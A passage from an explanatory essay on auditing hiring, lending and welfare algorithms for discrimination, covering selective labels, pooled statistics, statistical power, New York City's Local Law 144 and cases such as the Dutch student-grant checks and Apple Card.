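Lenders more often use a model to guess what refused applicants would have done, which is called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones, or that extrapolate from approved applicants. The weighting works if refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption can fail when a loan officer refuses people because of something she noticed in an interview but didn't write down.

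An automated system that uses only recorded data seems to avoid that difficulty, but a fixed cut-off creates another. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that an auditor can estimate exactly which combinations of accuracy and fairness are achievable if two conditions hold. The recorded characteristics must account for which outcomes are missing, and applicants of every kind must have had some chance of approval. A bank that refuses everyone who scores below 620 violates the second condition. Nobody with Amina's score of 612 got a loan, so the auditor has no similar borrowers to learn from.

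Past refusals are a poor substitute for outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes earlier work that treated a case as a failure if several decision-makers consistently rejected it. If the decision-makers all share a prejudice, this method counts people they rejected because of that prejudice as failures.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) tested reject inference, which means guessing the missing outcomes of refused applicants. The lending data came from a randomised trial and represented the full range of applicants. Reject inference improved credit scoring only modestly. Correcting the way the lender evaluated its models helped more, and raised profit by about 8% when the lender used the results to decide how many people to accept. The trial was meant to improve credit scoring, so these figures don't show whether reject inference would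 correctly estimate a gap between groups.

### What remains without those assumptions

An auditor who doesn't trust any of these methods can still report what would have to be true of refused people to overturn a conclusion. In the bank's example, the approval rates for creditworthy people are equal only if refused applicants in group A would have been four times as likely to repay as those in group B. If the ratio is any lower, the bank approved creditworthy people in group A more often. Someone who knows the local loan market may be able to judge whether a ratio of four is believable, even if they can't say what share of refused applicants in either group would have repaid.

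Some conclusions hold whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu and colleagues work out when an auditor can be certain that a better algorithm exists, measuring accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in approval rates. Suppose the bank approves all applicants of a certain type, and 60% of them default in each group. Refusing them would reduce mistakes in both groups, whatever the applicants it already refuses would have done. If the change removes the same share of each group's applicants, the gap in approval rates stays the same. This could help in US employment cases, where a practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose. The method is still theoretical, and the software and first applications are in development.

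Bounds can also help when an auditor wants to know what score a person would have received as a member of another group but can't run the system for a paired test. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) try to bound that score using only past records.

The method starts with a program that finds causal diagrams consistent with the data. A diagram might show, for example, that age affects the number of previous convictions, which affects a risk score. The researchers discard any diagram that contradicts common knowledge, such as one in which a conviction changes someone's age. A second program generates thousands of models that fit the data and the remaining diagrams but differ in their hidden causes. It calculates the effect of changing the attribute in each model, and the reported range covers the middle 95% of these effects.

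The method separates three effects. A direct effect goes straight from the attribute to the score, and an indirect effect passes through something the attribute influences, such as a criminal record. A "spurious" effect comes from causes that the attribute and the score share, such as where someone was born. For a change from group *a*₀ to group *a*₁, it equals

P(*y* under *a*₀ | *a*₁) − P(*y* under *a*₀ | *a*₀)

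which is the difference in high scores that would remain between the two groups if everyone belonged to *a*₀. In a simulation with 50,000 invented records, the ranges contained the true value of all three effects.

Rho and colleagues then studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. Black defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to receive a score above 5 out of 10. The researchers put the spurious effect of race between 23.5 and 27.7 points. This narrow estimate depends mostly on their diagram, which had no path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects were therefore zero from the start, and the spurious effect had to equal the whole gap. The researchers acknowledge that a different search program could produce a different diagram.

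The ranges were much wider where the diagram ruled out fewer possibilities. The direct effect of being over 30 was between a decrease of 23.5 points and an increase of 0.1. The indirect effect of being male was between a decrease of 5.8 points and an increase of 17.4, so an auditor could not tell whether it helps or harms men. As with the bounds for people of unknown ethnicity, more records of the same kind would not narrow this range much.

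### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Even complete outcome data can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a well-known case. US health systems chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted how much each patient would cost, on the theory that sicker patients cost more.

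The researchers had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit that compared its predictions with the bills would have found little wrong. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

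In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows the size of the disparity, but a new algorithm would not necessarily remove all of it. In models the researchers trained themselves, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

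*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that current audit rules could still let this happen. It describes the health algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing", and calls for audits to record who chose the target, which alternatives they considered and why any proxy represents the real goal. An auditor could use this record to decide where to look, but measuring the disparity would also require a second measure of the outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues had in the medical records. With Liu and colleagues' method, an auditor could judge accuracy by one such measure and fairness by the other. Their example uses future illness and the cost of care.

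Adding more inputs to a model can make this kind of error worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* considers models that predict arrests in place of crimes, since nobody has a full record of crimes. If the police patrol one area more heavily, its residents are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. Adding a person's address can therefore make the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. An auditor who checked the model only against arrest records would recommend keeping the address.

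Repayment records have a similar weakness. Suppose Amina's bank had charged her group higher interest in the past. More of them would have defaulted than at the rate everyone else paid, and a model trained on those loans would score the whole group as riskier. Approving refused applicants at random would not reveal the effect of the higher interest unless the bank also gave them the same terms as other borrowers.

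## How an audit can miss a disparity that is there

An auditor with accurate records can still miss a disparity by averaging over the wrong people, using too small a sample or checking the wrong groups. Companies can do some of these things on purpose. Much of the evidence comes from hiring, because New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring algorithms and one vendor let researchers study millions of its decisions.

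### Averages that cancel out

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs, and an algorithm recommends some of them to the employer.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Finance | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

An auditor who pools the two jobs finds identical rates for Black and white applicants because the disparities in the two jobs offset each other. Black applicants for the finance job have an impact ratio of 0.60, and white applicants for the warehouse job have one of 0.75, both below the four-fifths threshold. A Black applicant who wanted the finance job doesn't benefit from the high rate for warehouse work.

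Pooling can also show a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the algorithm recommends 80% of warehouse applicants and 30% of finance applicants, whatever their race. If 160 of 200 Black applicants apply for finance and 160 of 200 white applicants apply for the warehouse, with the rest applying for the other job, the pooled rates are 40% and 70%, a ratio of 0.57. The gap comes from which job each group applied for, so the auditor might ask whether both groups saw the warehouse advert.

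### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much disparity pooling can hide. The study used records from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screen job applicants. The records covered 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role being filled from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. The employer will probably reject the others without anyone looking at their applications.

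Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had already published a similar pooled result.

US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They counted a position as having "adverse impact" on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

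| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

A Bonferroni correction for testing 772 positions would require a *p*-value below 0.00006 in each and would miss many real gaps, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank / 772, and counts every result up to that point as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to about 5%. The uncorrected figures still matter to a regulator, who may investigate one employer without testing the other positions.

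The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants (39,986) and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants (115,317). These shares are larger than the shares of positions affected, perhaps partly because a gap is easier to detect where many people apply. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, gives the rounded figures of 26% and 15% as shares of applicants rather than applications. The paper's figures for applicants are 30.7% and 18.5%.

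Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. In management jobs, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, yet 14.7% of those positions had adverse impact even after correction. The company had tried to remove adverse impact from each model during development, but this didn't guarantee equal treatment of real applicants.

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers had no names to estimate it from. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They therefore expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected. But the percentages could be too high or too low if people who reported their race did better or worse than those who didn't.

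### Rejected everywhere

The same records show that the models rejected people from every position they applied to more often than independent decisions would have, a pattern no single employer could have seen. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the average rate, that share would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 under the same assumption.

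Pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days. Someone who plays badly once takes the same results to every employer that uses pymetrics in that period. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, so a second application could receive the same score.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in many ways, including jobs and countries, so the comparison doesn't prove that sharing a vendor caused the difference.

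The researchers also asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants on 495 models. All 939 people with results passed at least 52 of them. But if people applied only to a plausible range of jobs, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The data can't show whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. An audit of impact ratios would miss them either way, because they may not share a race or sex.

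### Too few people to tell

Some positions probably looked fair only because few people applied. With 15 Black and 15 white applicants and about half of them recommended, the gap in recommendation rates must reach roughly 36 percentage points to be statistically significant.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a disparity of a given size. To compare selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

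*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 50% and 45%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. A gap of 50% to 40%, which is exactly at the four-fifths line, needs only about 385.

Suppose Amina's bank approves 50% of majority applicants and 45% of applicants from her group, and an auditor has 200 applicants from each. The test has only about a 17% chance of detecting the gap. Even with unlimited majority applicants, the chance would rise only to about 30%, because the auditor would still have just 200 applicants from Amina's group.

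The bank could then report "no significant difference" and lead readers to think it treats both groups alike. Reporting the margin of error would be more informative. If the auditor observed the true gap of 5 points, the 95% range would run from about 15 points in the majority's favour to 5 points in the minority's, which is compatible with a serious disparity.

Auditors can get larger samples by pooling jobs, but then opposite gaps may cancel. To avoid this, they can calculate the *Z* statistic for each job, square it and add up the squares, so that gaps in both directions count. In the warehouse and finance example, the squares are 9.5 and 8.3. Their sum of 17.8 is far above 5.99, which chance alone would exceed one time in twenty, so the auditor can conclude that at least one job has a disparity. This method can detect a disparity even where each job is too small to test by itself.

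### Race and sex together

An algorithm can also pass on race and on sex but fail on the two combined. Suppose equal numbers of people in four groups apply for a job, and the algorithm selects them at these rates:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| White | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits of race and sex would each report an impact ratio of 1, but the ratio for Black women and white men is 0.67. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues called this kind of pattern "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018.

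An audit could test every combination of traits such as race, sex and age, but the number of groups grows quickly. Seven racial categories and two sexes make 14 groups, and adding five age bands makes 70. Having 1,560 people in each group would take about 109,000 applicants, and far more in practice because some groups are rare. An auditor may have to choose a few combinations in advance and acknowledge that the rest remain largely untested.

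Attempts to reduce one disparity can make another worse. Tomar looked at cases in which a method had narrowed a gap on race or on sex by at least one percentage point. In 69.9% of them, the method also widened a gap between combinations of race and sex or reduced accuracy for the worst-off combination. Rerunning an ordinary model with a different random seed produced the same pattern in 55.0% of cases. The method that sets separate cut-offs for each group did so in 94.2% of cases, but nearly all of those versions had lost too much accuracy for the audit to recommend them. Without that method, the overall rate was 46.9%, so the other methods did no worse than chance variation.

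### Testing a system that keeps running

A bank that uses a model for years needs to keep checking it. If it tests all the data collected so far at ten evenly spaced times, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single test. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may ignore a real one. The O'Brien–Fleming rule that Arcuschin and colleagues used controls the risk of false alarms, but only if the bank decides in advance when testing will end.

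A sequential test can run without a fixed end date. Suppose the bank runs every new application under both a majority name and a minority name and keeps a running score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 1.2 each time only the minority-name version is refused, and by 0.8 each time only the majority-name version is. If names have no effect, the two outcomes are equally likely and the expected score stays at 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the bank checks it.

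The bank can therefore raise an alarm when the score reaches 20. In the earlier paired test, the minority name lost out 60 times and the majority name 30 times, which would give a score of 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8³⁰, or about 70. With the same two-to-one split, the bank would typically need about 64 changed decisions to reach 20.

But a long period of fair decisions can delay the alarm. After 300 changed decisions split evenly, the score would be about 0.002. If an update then made the model biased, the bank would need about three times as many changed decisions to notice as it would if the score started from 1. The bank should reset the score to 1 after each update and set a higher alarm level to allow for the resets.

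### When a second run gives a different answer

Rerunning an audit can change its recommendation as well as which group comes out worst off. Tomar tested this with audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. In some runs, Tomar hid part or all of the race and sex data from the methods.

Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different samples of people, while the runs with hidden labels kept the same sample, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. It still shows that an auditor who gets a new recommendation after hiding some labels can't assume the missing labels caused the change.

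With no labels at all, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons. But three of the five methods then produced identical models, and the audit chose among them alphabetically. Counting those models as one lowers the figure to 43.7%. Tomar always kept complete labels for measuring the disparities, so the study provides little evidence about an auditor who doesn't know which groups the people in the final test belong to.

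Tomar proposes that every audit disclose nine things. Three describe the comparison: which methods the auditor considered, the rule for choosing between them, and which ones gave identical predictions. Three help readers judge the result: how much it changes in a rerun with complete labels, how many labels were missing, and whether they were missing more often for some groups. The last three concern the people affected: the gaps between combinations of attributes, the accuracy for the worst-off group, and which group that is and how often it changes between runs.

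Most of these disclosures take little extra work, since auditors already have the information or can get it from one more run. But Tomar has not tested whether they would help regulators understand audits better.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software. The audit must include impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

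The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that auditors may pool data from several employers and from different types of job. An audit can therefore follow the rules and still make the same mistake as in the warehouse and finance example. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they are not allowed to estimate anyone's race from proxies. This law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, though discrimination remains illegal under other laws.

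For software that gives scores, another rule has the auditor report the share of each group that scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The auditor will report a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of them are white and 60 are Black, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.43.

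Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the software alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit even if another using the same software doesn't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

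Some employers may also have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews that many hiring tools fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Lawyers might advise this because a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone bring a discrimination case that would cost much more than the law's fines, which can reach $1,500 a day.

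In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed the 116 audits they could find by November 2024. Just over half included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, partly because each audit contains many ratios. In 83% of the audits, race or sex data was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers asked what would happen if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. If *a* people in a group applied, the software selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants have missing data, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

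*s* / (*a* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Suppose the software selected 50 of 100 Black applicants and half of all white applicants, and another 50 applicants have no recorded race. The measured impact ratio is 1. If all 50 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 33% (if none of the 50 were selected) to 67% (if all were). The true impact ratio could therefore be as low as 0.67. Under the same extreme assumption about missing data, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. That figure falls to 28% if the applicants with missing data are divided between groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

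Auditors could narrow these ranges by publishing how many people the software selected from those with missing data, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If it selected 25 of the 50 in the example, the lowest possible rate for Black applicants would be 50 out of 125, or 40%. The ratio could then be no lower than 0.8.

### What officials found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP had not followed its own review procedure or consulted the city's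 technology office.

The department relied on complaints, but few were likely to reach it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring software, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. A rejected applicant also might not know that the employer had used an algorithm, let alone whether the law required an audit.

DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and asking some employers to demonstrate their software. WilmerHale reports in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that the department has since gained money and staff, and expects it to enforce the law more aggressively in general. That could lead to more published audits, but they could still pool different jobs and use the median score.

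### Audits that a company can game

An employer can legally improve its chances of a good audit result in several ways, including by choosing what the audit covers. DCWP allows an audit to cover only one region or period if the summary explains why. Suppose software selects, on average, 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.76, and 200 people from each group apply every month. The 12-point gap will vary by chance from month to month, and the smallest gap in 12 months will typically be about 4 points. An employer that audited only that month could publish a ratio of about 0.92 without altering any data.

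A vendor can do the same with models by training many versions of equal accuracy, testing them all on the audit data and selling the one that happens to look fairest. Researchers have called this "discrimination-hacking". The remedy, as with the clusters in the Dutch student-grant audit, is to test the chosen version on records that weren't used to choose it.

If an employer has too little data, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that had used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores give every group about the same result, whatever the software does to real people. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

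An employer that contributes some of its data to a pooled audit may also rely on the overall figures, even if other employers' results are better than its own. The summary need not show how much of the data came from that employer. If the employer sets a much higher cut-off than the others, its applicants may experience a disparity that the audit doesn't show.

An auditor may not notice any of this without access to the original records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring process. An employer could therefore look for an auditor who asks for less. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues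 found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Some employers replaced their 2023 audits with new ones at the same web address, so only people who had saved the old copies could compare the two years. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public register and keep past versions online. A register would make it harder to withdraw a bad result, but it wouldn't stop an employer from choosing a month with favorable results before publishing. To prevent that, the city could set the audit period in advance and require separate figures for every job with enough applicants.

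## How undetected disparities lead to criticism and loss of trust

An employer can withhold an unfavourable audit, but outsiders can still make their own comparisons. In the four cases below, the first public evidence came from people outside the organisation, who compared court cases, complaints, credit limits or screenshots.

| Case | Start | Exposure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-grant checks, Netherlands | 2012 | Mid-2023 | The minister stopped the algorithm in 2023 and apologised in March 2024. The state had set aside €141 million by April 2026. |
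| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2013 (risk model) | 2017 to 2020 | The government resigned in January 2021. |
| Apple Card, United States | August 2019 | November 2019 | New York's financial regulator reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. |
| Instacart price tests, United States | 2023 | 9 December 2025 | Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025. |

### The student-grant checks

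By 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, had given risk scores to more than 350,000 students, according to Holstege and colleagues. Each student whom inspectors visited knew only about their own visit, so journalists looked for a pattern across cases. According to DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*, they asked 32 lawyers about the 376 students they had defended and learned that nearly all had a migration background. Lawyers' clients aren't typical of everyone DUO checked, because many students accept a fine or can't pay for a lawyer, so the figure couldn't measure the disparity. But it was lopsided enough for the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, to stop the algorithm and order an investigation that could measure the disparity.

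DUO seems to have believed that its checks were fair. When reporters asked how it could be sure, it reacted with "bemusement", according to Ad Valvas, VU Amsterdam's independent newspaper. Inspectors never selected students by surname or ethnicity, so DUO didn't see how they could discriminate. Its own 2019 review had looked only for direct discrimination and would have supported that view.

DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) reports that one student suspected DUO had picked him out because of his Turkish background. He wrote to the agency, got no answer, and filed an official complaint in 2021. DUO called him to apologise only after the broadcaster NOS asked about his case in 2023, and admitted that it had paid too little attention to earlier signals. This is consistent with Algorithm Audit's finding that nobody had warned DUO about its criteria,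 since he complained about his visit and not about the scoring rule.

Compensating the students has taken longer than exposing the discrimination. In November 2024 Dijkgraaf's successor, Eppo Bruins, set aside €61 million for about 10,000 people whom DUO had fined or ordered to repay their grants. According to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*, €47 million of this was for refunds, an average of €4,700 each, and €14 million was for running the scheme. The first payments went to a few dozen students in February 2025.

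In April 2026 the government accepted that the state was liable for further damage and set aside another €80 million, half of it for administration. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that the 10,000 can each receive €2,000, and that another 12,000 people, who had inspection visits but no financial consequences, can receive €500. People can also ask for individual assessments, which may continue until 2030. The government now also accepts that pilot checks between 2009 and 2012 were flawed. DUO has poor records of the people affected, so they have to come forward themselves.

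Of the €141 million, about €54 million pays for administration. Some of the rest will go to students who did cheat. DUO often relied on hurried visits and conversations with neighbours, and it lost a quarter of the court cases. After a court ruled that DUO had obtained the evidence against one student illegally, the government decided to repay everyone without trying to determine who had cheated. If the disparity had been discovered earlier, there would have been fewer people to repay, and DUO could have repeated doubtful checks while students still lived at the same addresses.

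### The childcare benefits affair

The woman who won that court case had also been a victim of an earlier, much more damaging scandal. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check, and one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials often treated small errors as fraud and demanded the whole benefit back, which left many families tens of thousands of euros in debt.

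It took several investigations, rather than a single comparison, to expose this. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families whose payments it had stopped. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, together with two members of parliament, spent the following years asking for documents. Some parents who requested their own files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, which had the power to inspect the systems, found that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

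The tax authority's own staff had chosen the model's indicators, so it knew without a statistical audit that the model used nationality. It had stopped using nationality as an indicator in October 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called what had happened to the parents an "unprecedented injustice". The government, which had promised €30,000 to each wronged parent, resigned the next month.

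The disparity was only part of the injustice. The harsh repayment rules also ruined parents with no migration background, and might have caused a scandal even if the model had selected people at random. The resignation is therefore weak evidence of how the public reacts to a disparity alone.

### Apple Card

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019, and the bank decided how much credit each applicant got. On 7 November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the bank had offered him a limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple also reported a large gap between his terms and his wife's. A married couple looks like a natural paired test because the spouses share a home and often their money.

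But spouses can differ in ways that matter to a lender. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that the spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. In some couples only one spouse was named on the mortgage, and in others one spouse had several credit cards and the other had one. The department also ran a regression on nearly 400,000 applications from New York and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of an unlawful disparate impact.

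Women may still have received lower limits than men on average. If couples more often put the mortgage in the husband's name, wives will have thinner credit histories, and a regression that holds credit history constant will not show the resulting gap in limits. Adjusting for criminal records had a similar effect in the study of New York bail judges. The department acknowledged that unequal access to credit remains a systemic problem and said its findings on Apple Card did not prove otherwise.

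Goldman Sachs already had a programme to check its lending model for discrimination. When the department asked about individual complainants, the bank could give the reasons for every decision, such as debts or missed payments, but the customers hadn't been given these reasons. A service agent couldn't tell the entrepreneur why the limits differed, and federal law requires lenders to give reasons only when they refuse credit. New customers also had to wait six months before they could ask for a higher limit.

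Within days of the complaints, the bank dropped the waiting period and raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'. These changes could easily have looked like an admission that the original limits were unfair. The regulator answered 16 months later, concluding that a quicker way to review limits would have given customers a greater sense of fair treatment. This is a plausible judgement, but the regulator did not measure it.

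### Instacart's price tests

Instacart had offered price tests to retailers since 2023, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The company would not say how many customers the tests had affected. The practice was known in the trade. The law firm McCarter & English lists continuous testing on shoppers among the selling points of Eversight, Instacart's pricing software. But a shopper who saw one price for a box of eggs could not know that others saw four different ones until volunteers compared their screenshots.

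The company first disputed the report. According to TechSpot, it said that retailers control their own prices and that it uses no personal data to set them, but neither claim contradicted the finding that prices varied between shoppers. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, a senator announced a bill against individualised pricing on the day the report came out, at least 12 members of Congress wrote letters within two weeks, and Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had opened an investigation.

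Thirteen days after publication, Instacart ended the tests, saying they had left "some people questioning the prices they see". It still lets retailers and food brands test different discounts and promotions on different customers, so two people may pay different amounts for the same basket. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked for details of the company's pricing agreements and said its disclosures were hard to find.

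The experiment had not shown that any demographic group paid more, but Senator Chuck Schumer asked the FTC to assess whether the pricing had disparate impacts through proxies such as location or device. Stopping the tests protects future shoppers but doesn't reveal whether earlier shoppers paid more because of where they lived.

### Outrage at algorithms and at people

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight main studies to test whether the public is more forgiving of discrimination when a computer made the decisions. In one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Some read that a human resources specialist had systematically given women lower ratings, and the others read that a self-learning algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage at the discrimination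 was 73.4 for the specialist and 61.1 for the algorithm.

Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, which divides it by the typical spread of individual answers:

*d* = (73.4 − 61.1) / 29.2 ≈ 0.42

If each group's answers follow a bell curve, there is about a 62% chance that a randomly chosen person who read about the specialist would be more outraged than one who read about the algorithm. The difference is real, but many people were still furious with the algorithm.

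The researchers first tested 240 people and found no significant difference, then recruited more, which raises the risk of a false positive. But the final result was far beyond the usual threshold for significance, and the effect also appeared in five replications covring race, age and gender, with *d* between 0.26 and 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, so the effect in the general public may be near the lower end of that range.

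The company itself got little or no benefit. In another study, participants rated their outrage at the company before and after they learned about the discrimination:

| Company used | Outrage before | Outrage after |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | 23.6 | 64.5 |
| A human specialist | 11.4 | 60.2 |

Outrage rose less when the company used an algorithm, but only because people had been angrier about the algorithm to begin with. The final ratings did not differ significantly. In a later study, people compared the two kinds of company side by side and judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly (54 compared with 60). They also praised it less (42 compared with 51) when its screening led it to hire unusually many women.

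Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, an algorithm again provoked somewhat less outrage, but it made no significant difference to how strongly they felt that the company should apologise, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women. A sample of that size could miss a modest difference, but the result gives a company little reason to expect weaker demands for action.

Bigman and colleagues attribute the lower outrage to a belief that algorithms are less motivated by prejudice. But *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so this isn't simply a dispute between rival teams. Until someone explains the conflict, companies can't use this research to predict whether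 blaming their software would calm people or anger them.

The participants also knew for certain that discrimination had occurred, because it was part of the story. Amina doesn't know, and neither did the student who complained to DUO. These experiments therefore measure how people react after discrimination is exposed and can't show how they feel during the years when they only suspect it.

### Whether distrust spreads to other systems

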